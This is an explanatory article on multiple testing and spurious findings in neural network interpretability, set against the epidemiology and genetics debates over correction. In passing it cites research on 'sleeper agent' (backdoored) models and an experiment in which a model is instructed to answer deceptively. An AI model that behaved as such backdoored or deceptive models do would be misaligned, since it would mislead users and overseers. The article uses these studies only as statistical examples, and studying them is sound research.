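# Multiple testing and spurious findings in neural network interpretability

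## What do interpretability studies search through, and when is a finding spurious?

Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of a neural network carry a concept, such as the truth of a statement, and which parts produce a behaviour, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. A network has thousands or millions of candidate parts, so researchers nearly always examine many of them and report the ones that stand out. Some candidates stand out by luck alone, and a bigger search produces more of them. Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem. Critics of observational epidemiology argue that the same practice, applied to many exposures and subgroups of patients, has filled that field with claims that fail to replicate. Interpretability may have the same problem, and how badly depends on the size of its searches and on how one defines a false finding.

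### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and revises that list in a series of layers. Researchers call the numbers *activations* and the running list the *residual stream*. Each layer holds two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information from one token to another, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

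h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 represents the input tokens. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out or swap a single term and see what changes. Every later component can also draw on whatever an earlier one added, which makes for a great many connections.

### The tools

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can start from a component and look for its role, or start from a concept and look for the component that matches it. Both approaches involve a search, the first over possible descriptions and the second over possible components.

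The concept-first approach includes the *probe*, a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations. A researcher might record the activations at layer 6 for a few thousand true and false statements and fit a probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, layer 6 contains information about truth.

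A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, a candidate unit of meaning. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a model that was given an English prompt and switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The Qwen team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the bad answer and found one that responds to Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. Researchers also commonly compare each feature's average activation on two sets of texts and keep the features with the largest differences.

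Researchers learn what a part does by interfering with it. *Ablation* replaces an activation with a neutral value, such as zero or the average, while *patching* replaces it with the value from a different input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted copy, a third name replaces the second "John", and the model no longer prefers "Mary" to "John". The researcher runs the original sentence, patches in one head's activation from the corrupted run, and measures how much the preference for "Mary" drops.

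*Circuit discovery* repeats this across the whole network. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual routine. Researchers choose a behaviour and a metric for it, draw the network as a graph of components and connections, then patch away connections as long as the metric holds. The remaining connections form the *circuit*. The automated method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) drops a connection when patching it changes the metric by less than a chosen threshold. A circuit is *faithful* if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the connections and recover at least 85% of the model's performance, though according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

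### How large the searches are

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers still study it often. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Hanna and colleagues report that its graph, in the standard form, has 32,491 connections, or *edges*. Khadka describes the counting rule that gives this number. Every component connects to every later one, and each head counts as three destinations because it has three separate inputs (query, key and value, which determine where the head attends and what it copies). That gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

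This count treats a head as the same object at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate copy at each token position, which increases the graph for sentences like the Mary-and-John example to about 593,000 edges. For Llama-3-8B, a larger model, the graph has 25.7 million edges.

There are even more features to search through. The Qwen team trained an SAE on each layer of a 28-layer Qwen model, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. That makes 917,504 features at one sparsity setting, and the team released two settings. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers four places in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with two dictionary sizes, for about 21 million features in all. It also lists a single dictionary of 34 million features for one of Anthropic's models. Covering every layer is now common. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, published SAEs for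 every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Testing across more datasets and settings also increases the number of comparisons. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a standard SAE evaluation that picks the best one or five features for each of 113 classification tasks. With a dictionary of 32,768 features, that means comparing 3.7 million feature-task pairs. The evaluation chooses features on training data and scores them on separate test data, which makes the scores much more trustworthy. In circuit work, Hanna and colleagues scored edges in five ways, on six tasks, at 17 or more circuit sizes, producing at least 510 circuits. They did this to compare methods, and they plotted the comparison, but someone else could run the same search and report only the most attractive circuit.

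Researchers lose count of their tests most easily with probes, because probes are so quick to run. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that sweeping probes across layers takes little compute, while sweeping interventions takes a lot. Even a modest sweep over 12 layers, 10 token positions, 5 datasets and 4 probe settings involves 2,400 probes. A study's *search space* is every candidate that could have become its finding, including those nobody recorded.

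### Errors and their arithmetic

Suppose a probe classifies 100 new statements as true or false and gets 60 right. The *null hypothesis* is that the activations give the probe no information about truth, so each answer has a 50% chance of being right. In that case, the probe would get 60 or more right with probability 0.028. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The randomness comes from which statements were sampled, since the network is fixed.

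Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value falls below a level α, often 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real effect. If the probe's true accuracy is 60%, a test on 100 statements at the 0.05 level will give a significant result only about 62% of the time. A stricter level makes false positives less likely but lowers the power further.

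The significance level α applies to each test separately. If a researcher runs m tests and there are no real effects, the expected number of false positives is m × α. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, so m independent tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^m. For 50 tests at α = 0.05, this is 0.923, the example in Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*.

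| What someone tests at α = 0.05 | Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Molnar and colleagues' example | 50 | 2.5 | 0.923 |
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 7.2 | 0.999 |
| The probe sweep above | 2,400 | 120 | almost 1 |
| Edges of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 1,625 | almost 1 |
| Features in one Qwen SAE | 32,768 | 1,638 | almost 1 |
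| Features in all 28 layers | 917,504 | 45,875 | almost 1 |

The last column needs some care because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so a pattern that produces a false positive at layer 6 will probably produce one at layer 7 too. If all 12 layers always give the same answer, the chance of at least one false positive falls to 0.05. The expected number stays at 0.6 whether or not the layers are independent, but when they are correlated, the false positives tend to occur together.

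Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which two input variables affected the outcome and up to 998 others were pure noise. They then fitted a prediction model and tested which variables were important to it. The two real variables were always identified as important. As more noise variables were added, the number wrongly identified as important grew considerably, but it grew only modestly when the significance level was tightened to account for the number of tests.

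Any such tightening requires deciding which tests to count together. Statisticians call that set a *family*, and they control one of two error rates over it. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the positive results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes in a review of statistical practice that the FDR is the less strict of the two. The two rates are equal when there are no real effects to find, because every positive result is then false.

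*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 28,512 possible links between the heads of GPT-2 small and selects 1,051 of them at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.05. On average, no more than about 53 of the selected links should be false, though nobody can tell which. Testing each link at the 0.05 level without correcting for multiple tests would select about 1,426 on average, even if none of the links existed.

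Some studies don't correct for multiple testing. *Curved Inference II* (2026), a study of activation geometry in "sleeper agent" models, lists 20 primary tests and deliberately leaves them unadjusted, on the ground that strict corrections might hide real patterns in exploratory work. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 64%. The concern about missing real effects is fair, since filtering the examples had removed 40–60% of the sample. The rule of treating large effects as meaningful whatever their p-value is harder to defend, because small samples can also produce large effects by chance. The requirement that a finding hold in both of the models examined is a better safeguard.

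Many interpretability papers report no p-values. Instead, they rank features by a difference or keep the edges above a threshold. The multiple-testing problem still applies, because these methods select among noisy scores, and the highest score will tend to be too high.

### Three ways to be spurious

People call a finding spurious for at least three different reasons, and the corrections for multiple testing deal with only one of them.

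The finding may be a *chance pattern*, which exists only in the sample, like the noise variables that passed as important. Testing it on a fresh sample of prompts will usually show that it arose by chance. FWER and FDR measure this kind of error when the null hypothesis is that there is no pattern.

A spurious finding may also be an *unused pattern*, information that is in the activations but that the network does not use. A probe will find it again in any new sample, and more data will only make the p-value smaller. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model used a property by deleting it from the activations and observing the model's behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

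In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the individual features that align with a probe also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe for truth. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 200 of the two lists shared 22 features, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, where the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features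 do have some effect. Still, someone who used the probe to identify the mechanism would mostly have picked the wrong features.

In vision models, the mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer, so a search by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong layer.

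Finally, a finding may be a *misexplained effect*, where the intervention reliably changes the behaviour but the explanation is wrong. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing "truth" features from a model instructed to deceive changed its answers to 90 of 800 statements. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The features push the model towards saying "True" regardless of the facts, so it would be wrong to conclude that they control honesty.

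In a subtler case, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that patching a direction in the activations can change the behaviour even though the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims, treats this result as a warning. Sometimes several different features can each appear to influence one behaviour, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds no principled way to tell which of them, if any, is the true mechanism. This problem is called *non-identifiability*, meaning that incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. Even a p-value of one in a billion for the effect would not rule out any of them.

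## What is the multiple-testing critique of epidemiology, and how well does it hold there?

Epidemiologists and statisticians have disagreed for decades about how many of the failed claims from observational studies were chance patterns, and therefore how much correcting for the number of tests would help. In an *observational study*, researchers record what people eat, take or breathe and see who falls ill. In a *randomised trial*, they assign the treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups differ in other respects only by chance. Researchers can therefore use a trial to check an observational claim, and the best-known version of the critique rests on a set of these checks.

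### The 52 claims

In 2011 the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr published "Deming, data and observational studies" in the magazine *Significance*. They collected 12 articles on randomised trials that together tested 52 claims from observational studies. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and for five of them found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Young and Karr concluded that any claim from an observational study is most likely wrong, meaning that it will not replicate under a rigorous test.

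Young and Kindzierski, in *Multiple Testing and Multiple Modeling Problems with Observational Studies*, reprint the list. Sorted by treatment, it looks like this:

| Treatment | Articles | Claims tested | Confirmed | Significant in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants (vitamins C and E, beta-carotene, selenium) | 6 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Hormone therapy, with or without vitamins | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
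| Low-fat diet | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vitamin D and calcium | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Folic acid, vitamins B6 and B12 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If none of these treatments did anything and the 52 tests were independent, we would expect about 1.3 significant results in the opposite direction by chance, and five or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The tests were not independent, since three of the five reversals came from one article on hormone therapy. Still, the reversals suggest that a few treatments did harm.

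Other tallies from the period gave similar results. In the lecture slides *Everything is Dangerous*, Young (2008) counted one success among 20 observational claims that were later tested in trials. The slides also describe a study by John Ioannidis of highly cited medical findings. Later research had contradicted, or found smaller effects for, five of the six findings from non-randomised studies, compared with nine of the 39 from randomised trials.

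### Three causes and a remedy

Young and Karr blame multiple testing, bias and multiple modelling. In his slides, Young illustrates multiple testing with a paper that contained 54 p-values, the smallest 0.003. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which here raises the smallest to 0.162, well short of significance. Another group examined 133 foods at three points in time, 399 tests in all, and based its claim on a p-value of 0.029. Even if no food had any effect, about 12 of those tests would give a p-value that small.

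Bias is a systematic error that remains no matter how many people a study enrolls. The most common form in this field is *confounding*, where a third factor influences both the exposure and the disease. CrossFit's *Deming, Data and Observational Studies* (2020), a summary of the article, repeats Young and Karr's example of the HIV drug abacavir. Observational data linked abacavir to heart disease, but doctors had mainly given it to patients already at high risk of heart disease.

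Multiple modelling means searching through many analyses of a single question. Epidemiologists usually adjust for *covariates* such as age, income or smoking, and must choose which to include. Young and Miller (2014) point out in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?* that 10 covariates, each either in or out, give 2^10 = 1,024 possible models. One study of the chemical BPA had data on 275 chemicals in urine, 32 medical outcomes and 10 demographic variables, which allows 275 × 32 × 1,024 regressions, or about 9 million.

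Young and Kindzierski applied the same formula (outcomes × predictors × 2^covariates) to eight air-pollution papers from a prominent meta-analysis and found a median search space of 9,568 analyses per paper. These figures count the analyses that researchers could have run, and nobody knows how many they did run. Many of the analyses are also near-duplicates, much like probes on neighbouring layers.

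Under the remedy Young and Karr propose, someone other than the analysts divides the data into a modelling set and a holdout set. The researchers analyse the modelling set and write their paper, and the journal accepts or rejects it before anyone has seen the holdout result, so the decision can't depend on how striking that result is. The journal then prints the holdout result as an addendum, whatever it is. According to *In article in Significance Magazine, Young and Karr Propose Ways to Improve*, an announcement from NISS, where both men worked, they hold journals and funders responsible because individual researchers are only responding rationally to their incentives. The idea comes from the industrial quality theorist W. Edwards Deming, who wanted factories to control the production process instead of relying on inspection of the finished product.

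The holdout would catch most chance findings and discourage researchers from trying models until one gave the desired answer. But a study with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect has only about a 51% chance with half the data, so many true findings would appear to fail unless funders paid for larger samples. The holdout also would not remove bias. If doctors gave abacavir to the patients with the weakest hearts, both halves would show the same misleading association.

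### The case against adjusting

Many epidemiologists know this and still decline, on principle, to correct for multiple comparisons. The classic statement of their position is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (Rothman, 1990), by the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. Correction reduces false positives but misses more real effects. Rothman argues that routinely accepting more missed effects only makes sense to someone who believes in a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for any association. In Rothman's view, empirical science instead assumes that nature follows regular laws that observation can reveal, so researchers should follow up leads that may prove wrong rather than miss important ones.

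The trade-off is real, but wanting a correction doesn't require believing that every association tested is due to chance, only that most are. Suppose epidemiologists test 1,000 associations at the 0.05 level, with an 80% chance of detecting each real one. If 500 are real, they will find 400 of those along with 25 false positives, so about 6% of their findings will be false. If only 10 are real, they will find 8 of those along with about 50 false positives, so about 86% of their findings will be false. Rothman's policy works well in the first situation and badly in the second. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many of the associations epidemiologists test are real. Young puts the share of false claims in the field at 80–90% and mentions that Stuart Pocock put it at around 20%.

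In practice, most epidemiologists do as Rothman recommends and don't adjust for multiple testing, at least outside genetics. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, retell an anecdote from the epidemiologist Charles Poole about a meeting of statisticians on the problem. When the leader asked who had adjusted for multiple comparisons in the past five years or so, nobody raised a hand. Sjölander and Vansteelandt think that most epidemiologists approve of adjustment in theory but skip it because they cannot tell which tests to count.

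One example of the multiple-testing problem is a study of 277 people in northern Sweden by Bygren and colleagues, who asked whether a change in the food supply during a grandparent's early life affected the grandchild's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. They analysed each of the four grandparents separately for men and for women, for a total of eight tests. One was significant: women whose paternal grandmother had lived through such a change died of cardiovascular disease at 2.69 times the rate of other women (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 6.92, p = 0.04). Bygren and colleagues presented this as a finding in the paper's title. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 34%.

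Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, called this bad practice and corrected for 24 tests, counting the team's 16 secondary tests as well as its eight main ones. That raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.96. Correcting for the eight main tests alone gives 0.32, which is also not significant. Sjölander and Vansteelandt question the choice of either number, since one could also correct for every test behind the paper or every test in that issue of the journal. Counting secondary tests would let a researcher make any main result non-significant by running enough of them, while leaving them out makes the verdict depend on which tests the researcher had thought of as the main ones.

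Their own answer is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it with the data. One test matters to another only if both use the same people or if the truth of one hypothesis makes the other more likely. As a rough example, suppose the result for granddaughters and paternal grandmothers favours an effect by 3 to 1, each of the other seven results favours no effect by 10 to 7, and the starting odds are even. Someone who considers the eight hypotheses unrelated can ignore the other seven results and arrives at a 75% probability of an effect in that group. Someone who thinks that such effects exist in all eight groups or in none has to multiply the evidence together (3 × 0.7^7 ≈ 0.25, if the results are independent) and arrives at about 20%.

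Sjölander and Vansteelandt accept that someone who tests 20 unrelated hypotheses on separate data, and finds only "milk causes cancer" probable, may report that result without mentioning the other 19. They see no need for a correction here because the conclusion already takes into account how probable the hypothesis was before the test. Data that are three times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false raise its probability from 50% to 75%, but from 1% to only about 3%. Bare p-values don't include this starting probability. In practice, Sjölander and Vansteelandt recommend publishing all the p-values from related tests, uncorrected, and judging informally how much the disappointing ones should count against the exciting one.

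### Costs and context

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, replied that such informal judgement may be enough for one focused question and a handful of related tests, but that the effects of multiplicity in a large search are far beyond human intuition. They also object to routine correction. They argue that Bonferroni makes sense only where real effects are very rare and a false positive is so much worse than a missed effect that everyone concerned would accept a few percent power for each hypothesis. Few epidemiological questions meet these conditions.

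They also argue that the purpose of the analysis determines which tests to include in the adjustment, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Someone screening hundreds of chemicals to decide which deserve a proper study has to weigh false leads against missed opportunities. Someone estimating the effects of many foods at once wants the whole set of estimates to be as accurate as possible. In both cases the adjustment excludes the coefficients for age and sex, because nobody expects them to resemble the effect of a chemical or a food.

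Drug regulation, as Young describes it, fits this view well. There is general agreement that researchers must control for multiple testing when they claim that a new drug works, but the US Food and Drug Administration requires no correction for side effects. The mathematics is the same for both, but overlooking a dangerous side effect could kill people, whereas a false alarm mostly leads to further study. Young finds the difference in treatment inconsistent and would like to see both raw and corrected p-values, though Greenland and Hofman's argument gives a reason for the difference.

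Greenland and Hofman recommend *hierarchical models* for estimating many effects together. In a study of diet, an ordinary regression estimates the effect of each food separately. A hierarchical model adds a second level, which predicts each food's effect from its nutrients, and pulls the estimates towards those predictions. Noisier estimates move further, so a food that looks dangerous because of a few unlucky cases ends up close to other foods with similar nutrients. The model uses information that a Bonferroni correction ignores. Greenland and Hofman hold that no statistical method can determine how much evidence is enough, because people with different stakes in the answer weigh the possible errors differently.

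### Does multiplicity explain the failures?

The 52 claims are weaker evidence than the number suggests. CEBM, the centre for evidence-based medicine at Oxford, describes the count as informal, and most of the claims concern a few topics. Antioxidants account for 35 of them, and just two antioxidant trials account for 24. If people who choose to take vitamins also smoke less and see their doctors more often, observational studies would credit the vitamins with preventing many different diseases, and a trial would refute all of those claims for the same reason. The 52 claims are therefore closer to five case studies than to 52 separate ones. Young's 2008 list covered a wider range of treatments, including fluoride, growth hormone and knee surgery, and it contained one success.

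More important, a failure to replicate does not reveal its cause. Young and Karr offer three causes, but their count can't show which was responsible. Young (2010), in *Understanding the Role of Cohort Study Analysis*, puts bias at the top of "the big three factors", ahead of multiple testing and model searching. Bias can also produce false findings that survive correction for multiple testing. If confounding made two groups differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation in some outcome, the p-value would typically be about 0.26 with 1,000 people in each group, 0.0004 with 10,000, and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 50,000. The last of these would survive a Bonferroni correction for a trillion tests. Young makes the same point without the numbers, and cites an old rule of thumb against claims based on a *risk ratio* (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) of less than 2, whereas the ratio for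 smoking is about 8 to 10.

Young and Miller report that five of the observational studies Ioannidis followed up had p-values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.015. Well-designed trials later confirmed none of the five findings. The three smallest p-values would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests, and the two smallest after a correction for 50. So either the researchers had run a very large number of tests, or something other than chance produced the strongest of these results. Young and Miller correctly conclude that 0.05 is too lenient a standard, but a stricter one would not have caught every failure.

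Young and Kindzierski investigate the cause with *p-value plots*, which show the p-values of all the studies in a meta-analysis, ranked from smallest to largest. If there is no effect, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the points form a straight diagonal line. If there is a strong effect, nearly all the points lie near the bottom, as they do for 24 studies of asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. For six air pollutants and heart attacks, the plots looked like hockey sticks, with a run of very small p-values followed by a rising line. Young and Kindzierski find this mixture surprising because the small values imply an effect and the rest imply none, and they assert that multiple testing and modelling are a problem for the field. But a modest real effect can produce a similar bend. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting such an effect, about half the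 p-values will be below 0.05 and about a tenth will be above 0.5.

Observational research looks much better in a broader comparison. In 2024 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, compared the results of randomised trials and observational studies on the same health-care questions. It used a *ratio of ratios*, which divides the effect found with one design by the effect found with the other, so 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.15. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and an average near 1 can hide large disagreements in both directions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that observational estimates are usually worthless.

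The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Young and Karr asked whether a trial reached significance in the claimed direction. If an observational study finds a 20% reduction in risk and a trial finds 14%, the ratio of ratios is about 1.08, yet a trial of ordinary size could easily miss significance and be counted as a failure. Low power cannot explain the whole count, though, since trials with 80% power would have confirmed about 42 of 52 true claims. Young and Karr also began with claims that had attracted enough attention for someone to pay for a trial, and such claims tend to have effects inflated by luck or bias. The Cochrane reviewers instead compared whole bodies of research on a question. Searching and selective reporting probably distort striking individual claims more than average estimates, though neither result proves this.

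### Where strict correction worked

Genetics is the clearest case of a field that became much more reliable after adopting a severe correction. Until the mid-2000s, most researchers looking for the genetic causes of common diseases ran *candidate-gene studies*. They picked a gene with a plausible role in the disease, such as a serotonin-related gene for depression, and compared a few of its variants in a few hundred patients and healthy people, usually at the 0.05 significance level. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 reported associations with at least three studies each and found that only six had replicated consistently.

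Each candidate-gene study might involve only a few tests, but many laboratories tried many genes and published what worked, so a correction within each paper would have missed most of the testing. Having a biological explanation for a gene's effect gave little protection against false positives either. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 well-known candidate genes for depression in samples of up to several hundred thousand people. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

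Genome-wide association studies replaced guesswork with tests of variants across the entire genome. Because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, geneticists estimate that such a scan amounts to about a million independent tests of common variants. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the threshold they adopted, 5 × 10⁻⁸. Many thousands of associations have now passed this threshold, and most have replicated.

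Geneticists could not have achieved this with the stricter threshold alone. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has about a 0.4% chance at 5 × 10⁻⁸, so they would have found almost nothing if they had applied the new threshold to their old samples. Restoring 80% power takes about five times as many people, which is a modest increase for a million tests. But most genetic effects turned out to be so small that the old samples would have been inadequate at any sensible threshold. Geneticists formed consortia and pooled their data. A schizophrenia study published in 2014 had nearly 37,000 patients and 113,000 controls, and found 108 regions of the genome associated with the disease. Journals also came to expect replication in a separate group of people, which exposes errors that a small p-value does not rule out.

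Geneticists had an easier time with confounding, too. People inherit their variants at conception, so exercise habits or a doctor's advice cannot change which ones they carry. The main danger is ancestry, since populations can differ both in their variants and, for unrelated reasons, in their rates of disease. A genome-wide scan measures enough variants to estimate each person's ancestry and adjust for it. Researchers who study vitamin E have no comparable record of everything that leads a person to take it. A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would screen out chance findings in their field, but an association that arose because vitamin-takers were healthier to begin with would still pass it in a large enough study.

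## How can searching many layers, probes and datasets produce a finding by chance?

Geneticists could set a sensible threshold because they knew roughly how many independent tests a genome scan involves, and so how strong the best result could look by chance. Interpretability researchers can do the same calculation for their own searches. The strength of the best result expected by chance depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of candidates.

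### The best of many useless probes

A probe that has learned nothing about truth has a 50% chance of classifying each statement correctly when half the statements are true. Across samples of 200 new statements, its accuracy will vary around 50% with a *standard error* (the typical distance from the true value) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

Suppose a researcher fits one of these probes at each of 12 layers and reports the best. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.63 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer will score about 56% on average. If the researcher also tries 4 token positions and 8 datasets of the same size, there are 384 combinations, and the highest of that many draws averages 2.95 standard errors above the mean, or about 60%. On its own, a score of 120 out of 200 has a p-value of 0.003. But among 384 independent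 useless probes, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will score that high.

The table gives the average score of the best useless probe for other sample sizes and for a sweep of 2,400 probes like the one described earlier.

| Test examples | Best of 12 | Best of 384 | Best of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.1% | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
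| 5,000 | 51.2% | 52.1% | 52.5% |

With 200 examples, running 200 times as many probes adds 6.5 points. Using 25 times as many examples more than cancels that.

These figures assume that the probes' errors are independent, which is about right for separate datasets but wrong for neighbouring layers tested on the same statements. In the extreme case, if all 48 combinations of layer and position gave identical answers on any one dataset, only 8 independent results would remain, and the best of them would average 55%. A useless search of this size will therefore produce a best score between 55% and 60% on average.

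Someone would need to try more than 10⁴³ independent useless probes to have a good chance of seeing one score 95% on 200 examples. A researcher who gets such a score can rule out luck, provided that the examples are independent of each other and were not used to train or choose the probe. Each of these conditions fails more often than one might think.

### The largest chance correlation

A search through features usually ranks them by how strongly they are associated with a label, and the natural measure of this is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Even if a feature is unrelated to the label, its correlation over n examples will differ from zero by about 1/√n.

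To see how large the biggest of m such correlations will be, measure them in units of 1/√n, so that they behave like draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that one draw exceeds z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). The largest of m draws will be close to the value that we expect just one draw to exceed, where m × e^(−z²/2) = 1. Solving for z gives √(2 ln m), and converting back to a correlation gives

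largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, prove that for independent variables, n times the square of the largest chance correlation behaves like the largest of the squares of m normal draws.

For the 32,768 features of one Qwen dictionary, the rule gives 0.46 with 100 examples and 0.07 with 4,096. These values are slightly too high, since the largest correlation would average about 0.41 and 0.067 if the features were independent and normally distributed. SAE features are zero on most inputs, which makes the normal approximation even rougher when there are few examples. Even so, a correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence if the search used 100 examples, but far larger than chance would plausibly produce if it used 4,096.

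Searching all 28 layers of the model, with 917,504 features, raises the first figure only from 0.46 to 0.52, because the figure depends on the logarithm of m. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it. Chance alone can therefore explain a large effect only when there are few examples relative to the size of the search. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, make a similar point about psychology. They blame multiplicity for many false findings there, but add that it would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurements were precise.

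Combining several selected variables makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues use data on 90 people to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method selects 25 of these, and its prediction has a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's actual activity. Even 25 pure-noise variables chosen in advance would reach a correlation of about 0.53 on 90 people, because the regression can adjust 25 weights to fit the data. Selecting the best 25 from 47,292 noise variables would produce a much higher correlation. Fan and colleagues therefore argue for comparing the 0.92 with the best fit that noise could achieve in a search of the same size, rather than with zero.

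### Selection bias of the maximum

Searching also distorts real findings. Suppose all 12 layers contain the same information about truth, and a probe at any of them has a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test examples and independent errors, the best layer will score about 75%, but on fresh statements it will fall back to 70%. This overestimate is called the *selection bias of the maximum*, or winner's curse. The top-scoring candidate is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score.

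Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another avoids the bias that comes from reporting the best layer. Comparing that accuracy with the highest accuracy over all layers shows how large the bias was. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes to predict things like the last letter of a word, at 12 layers of 16 language models, with 800 examples per task. The difference was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. Twelve independent layers that all had a true accuracy of 75% would produce a bias of about 2.5 points. The measured bias was a little smaller, which makes sense because real layers are correlated and some are plainly better than others.

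Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a much larger effect in networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer by its test score rather than its validation score raised the peak score by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in the worst case. Part of this increase may reflect differences between people rather than luck, because the layer that works best for the people in the validation data may be a poor choice for the people in the test data.

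The researchers also asked whether an inner layer carries more information than the output layer. If they pick the layer with the highest test score, the answer is almost bound to be yes, because the highest of several scores is never below any one of them. Choosing the layer on validation data instead reversed the answer in 9 of 36 comparisons. A three-point bias may not matter when checking only whether the information is present, but it matters a lot when comparing two layers that differ by two points.

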